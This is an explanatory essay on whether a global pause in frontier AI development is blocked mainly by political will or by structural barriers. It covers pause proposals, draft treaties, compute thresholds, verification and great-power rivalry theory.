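# Political will or structural barriers: what stands in the way of a global pause in frontier AI development

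## What is a global pause, and what would it mean for one constraint to be the binding one?

In a global pause in frontier AI development, all the countries able to build AI systems more capable than existing ones would agree to stop doing so. The pause could last for a set time or until some condition is met, and people could keep using existing systems. Scientists, campaigners and a few legislators have called for something like this since 2023. Some observers think a pause is technically feasible and requires only a decision by governments, above all those of the United States and China. Others think rivalry between great powers would prevent one no matter who held office.

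*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and the work to build stronger ones. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was at the frontier that spring but is far behind it now. A pause would need a way to distinguish frontier work from other AI development, and an obvious candidate is *compute*, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI systems. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, argues in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for the power of the resulting system, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. This proxy is rough, and it gets rougher as developers learn to do more with the same chips.

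*Pacing* means deliberately slowing frontier development without stopping it. Each side gives up less than it would in a pause, but the parties have to agree on a speed and find a way to measure it. A permanent ban has no expiry date and no condition for lifting it. A pause by one country requires no treaty or inspectors, but that country makes the whole sacrifice while its rivals continue. Bill Gates made a related objection in 2023, when he doubted that asking one particular group to pause would solve the problem.

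### From a six-month pause to pacing

The demand for a pause reached a wide public about a week after the release of GPT-4, when the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter asked for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange one quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outsiders to audit. The Future of Life Institute explained that it did not want to halt AI research in general or take products off the market, and that only a very small pool of developers could do the work affected.

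Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories when the letter launched, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and by 5 May the Future of Life Institute had 27,565 signatures. No pause followed, and a year later the Institute observed that companies had instead put vast sums into infrastructure for larger models. Some critics had thought the letter too mild. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, wanted an indefinite stop because he thought learning to control such systems might take decades.

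On 22 October 2025 the Institute tried again, this time with a single sentence. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, gives its full text. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep control of it, and until the public strongly supports doing so. Superintelligence in this sense is AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks; elsewhere the word usually means AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all mental work. (Since September 2026 the Trump administration has also used "super intelligence", or "SI", for AI in general, which is a much wider sense.)

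The 2023 letter set a time limit and applied to the next generation of models. The 2025 statement sets a condition instead, and it applies to systems that nobody had yet built. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) treated it as a call for a ban, but Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, told Hardin that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. The statement comes closest to a pause that lasts until a condition holds, though its target is narrower than a full pause because companies could keep building stronger systems until they reached the threshold of superintelligence. Opponents reply that nobody knows where that threshold is. The Future of Life Institute reported almost 65,000 signatures in the first weeks and 134,015 by mid-2026.

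In September 2026 Alex Sobel, a British member of parliament, introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced another in the US Congress. The same month, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, published an essay arguing for pacing AI development, with outside evaluators inside the laboratories and cooperation between companies and between countries. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit such evaluators. As of early December 2026, both bills are still proposals and no government has a pause in force, alone or by agreement with others. Much of the debate has moved from stopping AI development to slowing it.

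### Telling will from structure

Political will is hard to measure because people mostly speak of it when something has failed to happen. *Defining Political Will* (Post, Raile and Raile, 2010) says it exists when a sufficient set of decision makers shares an understanding of a problem on the formal agenda, is committed to supporting a particular response, and sees that response as potentially effective. Whether the set is sufficient depends on the *veto players*, the actors whose agreement, or at least indifference, a change requires. Their number can range from one in a pure autocracy to many in a federal democracy, so one minister's enthusiasm does not by itself amount to political will.

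Post and colleagues also count capacity as part of will, because they do not want to credit leaders with will for backing policies that cannot work. That is reasonable for their case study, American health-care reform. For a pause, though, it would settle the argument by definition, since an inability to detect cheating would count as a lack of will. Transparency International's *What is political will?* defines will more usefully as the commitment of leaders and officials to pursue a set of objectives and to sustain the costs over time. Political will for a pause is therefore how much the leaders able to decide on one are prepared to give up and risk for it.

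A *structural barrier* is an obstacle that any leader would face. No world authority can enforce a treaty on a great power, for instance, whoever is in office. The distribution of power between states and the difficulty of detecting cheating are also structural barriers.

One way to tell a lack of political will from a structural barrier is to imagine different people in office under the same circumstances. *Understanding change as politics not political will* (Pedley, 2024), a note for development practitioners published by the British government, describes cases that can be sorted fairly well this way. In Ghana, a domestic violence bill met opposition inside the government for two years, including from the minister for women's and children's affairs, until a new minister from a civil society background backed it. In Sierra Leone, the city council of Makeni let property-tax collection stall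 because it would not challenge powerful interests, while in Bo the mayor and the chief administrator led the effort themselves and told citizens how the council was using the money. Who held office made a difference in both countries. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, the anti-corruption body has nationwide jurisdiction, but a complex and decentralised administration limits what it can achieve, and a more determined director would still have to work within that administration.

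Pedley concludes that "lack of political will" often hides a *collective action problem*, in which several parties would gain from acting together but each has reason to hold back or cannot coordinate with the rest. This is a fair warning to people who think a pause only takes courage. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make, since a leader who does not want to act has an incentive to describe the obstacle as structural. Lobbying and elections are borderline cases. A president who expects to lose office over a pause faces a constraint, but it belongs with political will because it varies with the president, the donors and the voters.

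Evidence that political will is missing also has to be independent of the outcome. If the absence of a pause counts as proof, the claim can never turn out false. Post and colleagues suggest more independent signs, such as the resources leaders put into analysing a problem, how much their reputations would suffer if they went back on what they have said, and whether a policy comes with funding and sanctions.

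### What it means for a constraint to bind

A *binding constraint* is the obstacle whose removal would change the outcome while the other obstacles stay as they are. The term comes from the mathematics of optimisation, and Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, turned it into a tool for economic policy. Their problem was that poor countries usually have many things wrong at once, while governments have only so much political capital to spend on reform. They write the effect of a distortion τⱼ (a gap between what an activity is worth to society and what it is worth to the people who carry it out) on average welfare u as

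du/dτⱼ = −λⱼ + Σᵢ λᵢ ∂(μᵢˢ − μᵢᵖ)/∂τⱼ

Here λⱼ is the direct gain from easing distortion j by a small amount. The sum covers the side effects on every other distorted activity, where μᵢˢ and μᵢᵖ are the social and private values of activity i. Those side effects can shrink the gain or even turn it into a loss, and nobody can work out most of them beforehand. So they advise governments to target the distortion with the largest λ, which need not be the largest distortion. A country may tax foreign borrowing heavily and gain almost nothing from abolishing the tax, if what holds it back is that firms see nothing worth investing in. Rodrik (2010) later put the principle more simply: constraints do not all bind equally, so the task is to find the most serious one.

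To test whether a scarce resource is holding an economy back, Hausmann and colleagues check whether it is expensive. Brazil and El Salvador both saved little, but only Brazil was clearly short of savings. In 1998 its foreign debt was 460 percent of its exports and its real overnight interest rate was over 30 percent. El Salvador had an investment-grade credit rating, and its banks had more money than domestic borrowers wanted. When Salvadorans abroad sent more money home, domestic saving fell by almost the same amount and investment did not rise. El Salvador had also ended a civil war, reformed its courts, privatised utilities and opened its economy, but after a brief spurt it still grew slowly. In Hausmann and colleagues' view, it had removed several obstacles but not the binding one. The Dominican Republic reformed much less and grew fast for over a decade, until a banking crisis in 2002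 suggested that its weak institutions had become the new constraint.

By the same reasoning, if governments wanted a pause and lacked only the means of checking on each other, they would probably be trying hard to get them, for example by funding detection methods or by offering access to their own data centres in return for access to a rival's. If workable methods existed but went unused, political will would more likely be the obstacle. The Dominican case suggests that a pause leaders signed in a moment of alarm could still fail later over verification.

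The analogy fails in one respect. In the growth model, a government gets some direct gain from slightly easing any constraint with a positive λ. But states either reach an agreement or they don't, and a government can ease a constraint substantially without bringing them any closer to signing.

### The price of a pause and the will to pay it

Structural barriers determine how much a country would have to give up to pause (p), and political will is how much its leaders are ready to give up (w). A country can accept a pause if w is at least as large as p, and a global pause needs this to hold for the United States and China at the same time.

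The price has two main parts:

p = c + qL

A country that pauses gives up c. It would lose a further L if its rival carried out a *breakout*, a secret or sudden advance while the others kept to the pause, and q is the chance that this happens and the response comes too late. The expected loss from pausing is therefore c + qL. In an invented example, c is 2 and L is 20. If cheating is hard to detect and q is 0.3, the expected loss is 8. If inspections and a longer warning time bring q down to 0.05, it falls to 3. Political will is the largest expected loss a leader would accept to pause, and it is higher in a leader who thinks AI could kill everyone. Here, high will is 6 and low will is 2.

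| | Low price (3) | High price (8) |
|---|---|---|
| **High will (6)** | This country can accept a pause | Structure binds |
| **Low will (2)** | Will binds | Both bind |

If a government strongly wants a pause and would lose little by it, nothing on its own side stands in the way. If it would lose little but has little desire to pause, a change of mind or of government would be enough. This is roughly the situation people have in mind when they say that a pause needs only a political decision. If leaders want a pause but would lose too much by it, speeches and petitions would do little, but better verification would help a lot.

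When political will is low and structural barriers are high, neither constraint is strictly the binding one. Suppose will is at 2 and the barriers mean a pause requires 8. Raising will to 6 would not be enough, and neither would lowering the requirement to 3. Doing both would produce agreement, but either effort fails alone, and its failure looks like proof that the other camp was right. A campaign that works on one constraint should therefore not expect visible results until someone else has dealt with the other.

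Which constraint counts as binding depends on how far political will and structural barriers could each plausibly move, and much of the disagreement is about those two ranges. Leaders with a will of 9 would agree to a pause even when the barriers are high, so calling structure the binding constraint means that nobody likely to hold office would have that much will. Calling will the binding constraint means that these countries could realistically have leaders who would agree to a pause despite the existing barriers.

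L also depends on the terms of the pause. The Future of Life Institute argued in 2023 that a six-month pause was too short for other countries to catch up, which implies that L would be small. A prohibition with no end date gives anyone who cheats much more time to work, though it may require countries to give up less in the meantime if it covers only superintelligence.

A pause between two parties needs enough will from both, so the more reluctant one decides whether it happens. If American will is 6, Chinese will is 2, and the threshold for each is 3, there is no pause, and more enthusiasm in Washington changes nothing unless it leads to an offer that lowers Beijing's threshold. The same holds if the countries are swapped. The two sides also affect each other, because a rival whose leaders care little about the pause is more likely to break it, which raises q and therefore the threshold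 for the side that does care.

Structural barriers can also lower political will directly. Few leaders spend political capital on something they expect to fail, and political will, as Post and colleagues define it, requires a response that decision makers regard as potentially effective. The Future of Life Institute made a similar claim about AI companies. It believed they would like a pause but might feel competitive pressure to continue, which a public commitment by all of them would relieve. If governments are in the same position, better verification would lower the will a pause requires to 3, and might also raise existing will from 2 to 6 as leaders who had dismissed the idea began to take it seriously.

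Political will also affects the structural barriers, since governments that want a deal can fund research on verification and let inspectors in. Low will alone is weak evidence about which constraint binds. Leaders may not think frontier AI is dangerous, in which case somebody has to persuade them that it is, or they may see the danger but think a pause is hopeless until somebody shows them one that could hold.

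## Why do some hold that a pause needs only a political decision?

People who think a pause needs only a political decision usually argue that superintelligence nobody could control would harm the country that built it along with everyone else, so every government has a selfish reason to stop. They add that only a few companies can build frontier systems, and all of them depend on a narrow supply chain for chips. In their view, the United States and China could together persuade or compel the rest of the world to go along. They think the leaders of both countries have not acted because those leaders do not yet believe in the danger, and that beliefs can change quickly.

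The plainest version of this view comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded. Its governance team published a draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) says the treaty would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments put it into effect today, but that the political will to do so does not exist.

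### A danger to the country that builds it

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. They worry about *alignment*, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Developers run a training process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers in a model rather than writing the goals in by hand, and they can interpret very little of the result.

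The case for a treaty requires much less certainty than the book's title implies. Scher and colleagues think a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify a halt. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, in which 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Scher and colleagues add that governments unworried about losing control of AI might still want a halt because of mass unemployment, misuse by terrorists or the risk of war.

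A shared danger may not give rival countries a reason to hold back, since each may prefer to be the one that builds superintelligence. Joe Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, uses a simple example in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* to show when it does. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50 percent if a country rushes to superintelligence and gets there first, and 60 percent if its rival gets there first. If neither rushes, the chance is 10 percent, and the two share influence over the world that follows.

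If extinction has a value of 0 and a world led by one's own country has a value of 1, then racing against a rival that also races is worth 0.5, and holding back is worth at most 0.4, so racing is better. If the rival holds back, racing is still worth 0.5, but holding back is worth 0.9 × m, where m is the value of the shared world, so holding back is better if m is more than about 0.56. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, in which each side does best to cooperate if it expects the other to, and to defect if it doesn't. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, by contrast, each side would gain by racing whatever the other did. Carlsmith warns that in a stag hunt, the assumption that the rival will race can be self-fulfilling.

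The result depends heavily on how large leaders think the risk is. If a president thinks it is 5 percent with a rush and 1 percent without one, m has to be above 0.96, and even a mild preference for national leadership makes racing attractive. Carlsmith accepts that a government with these beliefs might not want a slowdown even if everyone else agreed. So only leaders who think the danger is large have a selfish reason to stop, and Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough. This fits the view that what is missing is political will. But those leaders would have to be persuaded by figures that are expert opinions, and nobody has a way to measure the risk.

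### Few builders and a narrow supply chain

Frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips, and very few factories can make them. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), one company, TSMC of Taiwan, produces about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. TSMC relies on equipment from ASML, a Dutch firm. The data centres that house the chips are huge and use a great deal of electricity, so they are hard to hide. Enriching uranium is similarly hard to hide because it takes rare equipment in large buildings.

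Better algorithms also improve AI, however. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that they cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third every year. If that continued, a training run that now needs a large data centre would eventually fit on consumer computers, and controlling the chip supply would no longer stop anyone. Scher and colleagues therefore propose restricting algorithm research as well. They believe that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance it, few enough for governments to keep track of.

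The two leading powers would also need other countries to join the pause. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might last a couple of years before someone else did. They expect most other states to join in return for security and access to AI, or under economic pressure. Carlsmith doubts that every country would sign willingly and gives North Korea as an example. A holdout without access to chips would matter little at first, but more as algorithms improved.

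### How fast leaders could change their minds

AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, a 2022 essay by the researcher Katja Grace, was an early complaint that people worried about AI had dismissed a slowdown without thinking about it. Grace had no strong view on whether anyone should try to slow AI research, but thought the first guess should be "probably" rather than "of course not". PauseAI, a campaign group founded in 2023, goes further and organises protests for an international treaty, on the theory that public pressure can bring the question to leaders' attention.

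Yudkowsky and Soares point to the Second World War as proof of what governments can do once they are convinced. According to Carlsmith's account of their argument, the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about six trillion of today's dollars. The example shows that governments can commit people and money on this scale. It is weaker evidence that they would do so for a pause, because the Allies were fighting an enemy, and a frightened government could just as easily spend that much on winning the AI race.

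Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, compares cooperation on AI to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in World War II. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he recalls that the two countries planned the war together although they distrusted each other and the Soviets were spying on the American atomic bomb project. He imagines hundreds of American and Chinese officials in constant contact over AI. The threat from Hitler held the wartime allies together, and to cooperate in this way, leaders would have to see uncontrolled AI as a similar threat.

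Alarm might also come too late. *The Closing Window* (2026), another paper from MIRI, analyses how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they want to use it, for instance because chips have spread or algorithms have improved. Advocates cite this risk as a reason to hurry. It also means that the claim that a pause needs only a political decision holds only for a limited time, and nobody knows how long.

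### What governments would be agreeing to

The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, limits training by the total number of arithmetic operations in a run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need no approval. The ban is strict enough to cover DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Its makers could keep running it but could not train another model on that scale.

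To enforce the limits, intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers, and officials would track new ones from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in a common training format. At half that speed, 16 would take about four years to reach the banned level of computation, but only about two weeks to reach the level that needs approval. The chip rule would therefore make large secret training runs difficult but do little to stop medium-sized ones.

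Scher and colleagues also want to ban research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to check. Governments would interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers, and inspectors would check that medium-sized runs used only approved methods. Without these bans, better algorithms would soon make the limits largely ineffective. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, after four years a run at the 10²⁴ limit would match the results that now take about 8 × 10²⁵. The draft makes exceptions for narrow applications such as self-driving cars.

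An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run the treaty, and each country could also check the other independently. Countries outside the treaty would face export controls on chips and chip-making equipment. If one of them worked towards superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and eventually take stronger measures to disrupt the project. Carlsmith acknowledges that the last resort might involve cyberattacks or physical strikes, with a risk of war between great powers. Whether an inspector could detect a violation is a separate question, though *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, finds that checks on data centres could be possible within a few years.

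Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a halt would require the United States to give up its lead, both countries to risk exposing secrets to inspectors, companies and investors to lose money, and everyone to forgo some benefits of better AI. They think the halt might have to last for decades. A single summit would not be enough for that, because successive American presidents and Chinese leaders would have to keep accepting these losses. Since they do not expect anyone to sign the full treaty soon, they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions as political will grows.

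### A slower race with a pause in the middle

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, contains a less severe proposal called Plan A. It describes, year by year, what its authors think governments should do. In this scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI systems match the best human experts, and start again in 2040. Without the agreement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread the development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

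Plan A mostly controls the pace of AI development, and pauses it twice. In *A short summary of AI 2040*, both countries first declare their compute. The whole world then stops new training runs during the negotiations, and training resumes under joint rules. Companies have to publish their algorithms, and both governments raise a ceiling on capabilities at the same rate. During the long pause from 2035, huge numbers of expert-level AIs work on alignment inside guarded data centres.

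*Plan A* assumes an unusually wise American government but tries to portray everyone else realistically. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project, explains the project's reasons for thinking China would accept the plan: China shares some of the same fears, and because it is behind, an enforced tie would improve its position. Neither side has to trust the other. *Plan A* estimates that investigators could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

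One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China could sign an agreement and cheat, since it would gain from slowing the United States even if its secret project failed. The blog's authors put such a project's chance of success below 10 percent. Kokotajlo also told Rodriguez and Cox that Chinese progress largely follows American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. If he is right, China would gain less from cheating than it seems, though a Chinese government that thought it was close to overtaking the United States would see things differently.

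Another worry is that the deal could collapse after companies have kept building data centres throughout the slowdown. Tom Davidson, whose criticism the project reports in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, calls this extra compute "dry tinder" for a sudden burst of progress. Plan A proposes making the build-up reversible. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each side could hold a switch that disables the other's new data centres, or the United States could build in Mongolia and China in Canada, where the rival could destroy the buildings without starting a world war. Such measures would reduce what a country loses if the other breaks the deal, but they would also require each government to put its most valuable industry within its rival's reach.

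The MIRI draft and Plan A differ most on research. The MIRI draft would ban dangerous research, while Plan A would make all research public so that outsiders could see who was taking risks. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic said that publication would help somebody find an algorithm efficient enough to run superintelligence on modest hardware. Kokotajlo's team replied that limiting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but that they were open to tougher measures if there were political will for them. They also consider a full shutdown, which they call Plan S, a serious option that might be better.

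Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend". A reader of the announcement thought this left out a likely alternative, in which a frightened American government takes over the AI companies and keeps the technology for itself. The authors give Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Kokotajlo estimates that even if it did happen, the risk of total catastrophe would be about 15 percent.

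### Deciding when to start again

Before signing, governments would also need to know how the pause could end. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until alignment research has a years-long record of success, experts agree that the methods work, and there are strong controls on misuse. Plan A aims to end the pause in 2040 but allows it to continue if alignment is still unsolved. Yudkowsky and Soares would use the time to make people more intelligent, so that smarter researchers could solve alignment. Carlsmith expects this approach would take well over a decade.

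Past treaties offer little guidance on when to end a pause. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none that named specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mostly deal with how a single country can leave. Finke therefore separates a *relaxation condition*, which raises the limit on training, from a *termination condition*, which ends the agreement.

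A fixed end date is easy to check, but companies would spend the last years preparing for it. A council of experts could judge the danger more accurately, but governments might disagree with it and resent having handed over the decision. Finke would combine the two by setting limits for a fixed period and creating a new organisation at the start to work out the conditions for relaxing them afterwards. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

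The notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. If a country outside the treaty obtained enough chips and began building, a member could give notice and be free to respond by the time the data centre was ready. This protects members against outsiders and might make countries more willing to sign. It would also mean that the race could resume at any time with only four months' notice.

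Waiting also carries risks. Carlsmith assumes that about 0.75 percent of people die each year and that other threats, such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics, have a 0.1 percent annual chance of destroying civilisation. If safe superintelligence would remove those risks, another year of pause is worthwhile only if it cuts the danger from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks this would be easy for several years but much less certain for decades. A rule requiring near-proof of safety could therefore prolong a pause after it had begun to do more harm than good.

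### What would still be hard with enough will

Carlsmith takes a position between the two camps. He calls widespread political will the "first and most central bottleneck" and thinks it could grow a great deal as AI begins to change people's lives. But he expects serious obstacles to remain even then, especially in an agreement between rivals.

Carlsmith worries most about algorithms. Research on them needs no giant buildings, so one country would find it very hard to know whether another had stopped. Using an estimate that the computation needed for a given result halves every eight months, he calculates that a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up in just over two years if the leader stood still. With a hundredth, it would take about four and a half years. That is much less than the decade or more that Plan A estimates for a project with 1.5 percent of the world's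 chips. The figures are not directly comparable, because Plan A estimates the time to a decisive advantage and assumes that the deal slows algorithmic progress. But they show how much Plan A depends on that slowdown. Carlsmith also expects progress to slow in a pause, unless AI systems take over the research and speed it up.

Approving new systems would be difficult too. A national regulator can read a company's secrets and keep them from competitors, but in an international body, some inspectors would come from the rival state or might secretly work for it. The United States could hardly prove that its next system was safe without showing China how to build it. If nobody shared anything, the parties could pause development but would have no agreed way to resume it.

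Restraint could also backfire. Surveillance strict enough to catch secret research would be frightening, and a single international project, or one dominant country enforcing the rules, could gain dangerous power. Democracies might give up their lead to authoritarian governments that then used it against them. A badly run slowdown might provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. Carlsmith still supports serious efforts at restraint, alongside technical work on alignment. He guesses that a large coalition could use controls on compute to hold back the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, but that the difficulty of policing algorithms might prevent a pause from lasting decades.

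## Why do others hold that great-power rivalry rules a pause out?

People who think rivalry rules out a pause expect one to fail even if American and Chinese leaders believe every warning about superintelligence. Their reasoning comes from the *realist* school of international relations, which explains states' behavior mainly by their need for security. They argue that because nobody can make a great power keep its word, each government will prefer a dangerous race to the risk of being the only one that stopped.

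### Nobody to enforce a deal

Kenneth Waltz gave the best-known statement of this view in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He described relations between states as *anarchy*, meaning only that states have no authority above them. A company that breaks a contract can be taken to court, but a state that breaks a treaty faces whatever other states are willing to do about it. If China signed a pause and then secretly trained a stronger model, the United States could complain to the UN Security Council, where China has a veto. The United States has a veto too, so China could do no better against an American violation.

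States in this position also have reason to watch what their partners gain. Joseph Grieco, in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), wrote a state's satisfaction with a deal, U, as

U = V − k(W − V)

where V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is its sensitivity to the gap. Suppose a pause is worth 4 to the United States and 6 to China, which uses the time to catch up in chip-making. If k is 1, the American total is 2 and the deal is still worth having. If k is 3, the total is −2, and the United States turns down a pause that would have left it better off. The gap has the opposite effect on China, whose satisfaction rises with k. So a pause that helps the country behind to catch up will tend to put off the country ahead.

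John Mearsheimer argues in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that because no state can be sure of another's intentions, now or in twenty years, the safest course is to become much stronger than everyone else. On this view, the United States would try to keep its lead in AI whatever Beijing promised, and China would try to end that lead.

Actual policy has been less consistent. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, the analyst Paul Triolo recounts that the United States banned exports of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, in April 2025. By December it had agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200 under certain conditions. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take this as a sign that the American government has not consistently tried to race. A government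 that cared above all about relative gains would be unlikely to sell its rival better chips. The distribution of power had barely changed in eight months, so the reversal probably had another cause, such as lobbying or the president's priorities.

### Promises that later leaders can break

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational governments ever fight. War destroys things that both sides could have kept, so if one state has an 80 percent chance of winning, both should prefer to split the stakes roughly 80–20 without fighting. One of his answers was the *commitment problem*, in which two sides would gain from a deal but cannot credibly promise to keep it.

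Suppose a war would cost each side a tenth of the stakes, and the stronger state can expect 0.7 of the stakes from fighting now. But its rival is growing quickly, and soon the stronger state's chance of winning will drop to 30 percent. The rival could then expect 0.6 from a war, so it would concede no more than 0.4. To avoid a war today, the rival would promise to concede 0.7 later, but it will have no reason to keep that promise once it is stronger.

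A pause raises the same difficulty. The United States would give up part of its lead now in return for Chinese restraint later, but by then China might have caught up and see no point in waiting. Chinese leaders would have to trust future American presidents to keep the agreement, though in 2018 the United States left a nuclear agreement with Iran that the previous president had negotiated. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence and argues that commitment problems also create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state develops it.

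Powell (2006) warned that "commitment problem" becomes a catch-all label if it means only that states cannot bind themselves, since that is true of every agreement they make, including the ones they keep. He traced commitment problems to large, rapid shifts in power. If he is right, a pause that froze the two countries' positions would be easier to keep than one that let them change, because neither country would expect to become much weaker. The danger would come from whatever kept changing during the pause, such as chip production or secret work on algorithms.

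### What AI adds

AI has both civilian and military uses. A model that finds mistakes in a bank's software can also look for weaknesses in a power grid, so a government cannot easily stop the military work and keep the commercial benefits. When the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, it cited military uses. Triolo objects in The Cairo Review that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian and have little or no connection with its armed forces. China retaliated against the export controls by restricting rare earths and other critical minerals, and Huawei began rebuilding the chip supply chain at home. This exchange is a *security dilemma*, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make its rival less safe and provoke a response.

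A lead in AI might also be decisive. Some analysts fear that superintelligence could locate an enemy's missile submarines and mobile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. The country that had the superintelligence could then attack without fear of nuclear retaliation. Rendall and colleagues report that Fearon himself doubts this, because he expects countermeasures to defeat even a superintelligence. Others expect any advantage to be brief because spies will steal the technology. But governments still act on such fears. Triolo suggests that if Beijing believed American companies were nearing human-level AI with chips made in Taiwan, it might take action against the island that it would not otherwise consider.

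Finally, a state that stops cannot be sure its rival has. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but a photograph of a data centre does not show what the models inside can do. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is hard to count and that assessments of its abilities are often wrong, so two governments could each believe they were ahead. People disagree even about models that anyone can download. Triolo took the models that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in late 2024 and early 2025 as proof that China could build advanced AI despite the export controls, while Jack Clark of Anthropic said DeepSeek's abilities had been over-hyped.

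### Chatham House on the deadlock

Chatham House, a policy institute in London, has published the fullest recent statement of the pessimistic view. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that international rules for AI have failed even though experts foresaw the dangers, and that the present political economy of AI makes binding coordination "close to impossible". They write about AI governance in general, and a pause would require more of states than most of the rules they discuss.

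The main barrier of the four they describe is rivalry between the two leading powers. The United States has no incentive to constrain its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home if it chooses. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential training processes and *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained system. Other countries mostly want access to the technology or investment in it, and are less interested in strict rules.

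International institutions are also weak. The United Nations cannot enforce rules on AI against a powerful member, and because it seeks consensus, it tends to settle on the least that everyone can accept. Private companies have far more money and expertise than the officials who might regulate them. An industry estimate from December 2025 put the largest cloud companies' capital spending for 2026 at $527 billion. The European Union set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act, and Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years. The last barrier is a decline in shared facts and values. Trust in science and government has fallen, and developers have reasons to hide what their systems can do, so countries struggle to agree on how large the risks are.

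Only some of these obstacles are structural, meaning that any leader would face them. Any Chinese government would hesitate to show its best models to foreigners, and any American president would have to deal with a UN that lacks enforcement powers. But Wilkinson and colleagues say that the United States "currently prefers" to shield its industry from regulation, and another president might not. Governments could also give their regulators more money.

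The study's other main claim is that a crisis could open the way. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, states agreed binding conventions on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had blocked. Wilkinson and colleagues compare three later crises to find out when this happens:

- In 2008, banks failed in all the major economies at once, people broadly understood how the failures spread, and central banks already had the power to act. Governments created the Financial Stability Board and agreed stricter capital rules for banks.
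- In 2017, the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally because no institution had jurisdiction.
- COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people by the official count. Governments argued over its origin, competed for vaccines and blamed one another, and they built little that would help with the next pandemic.

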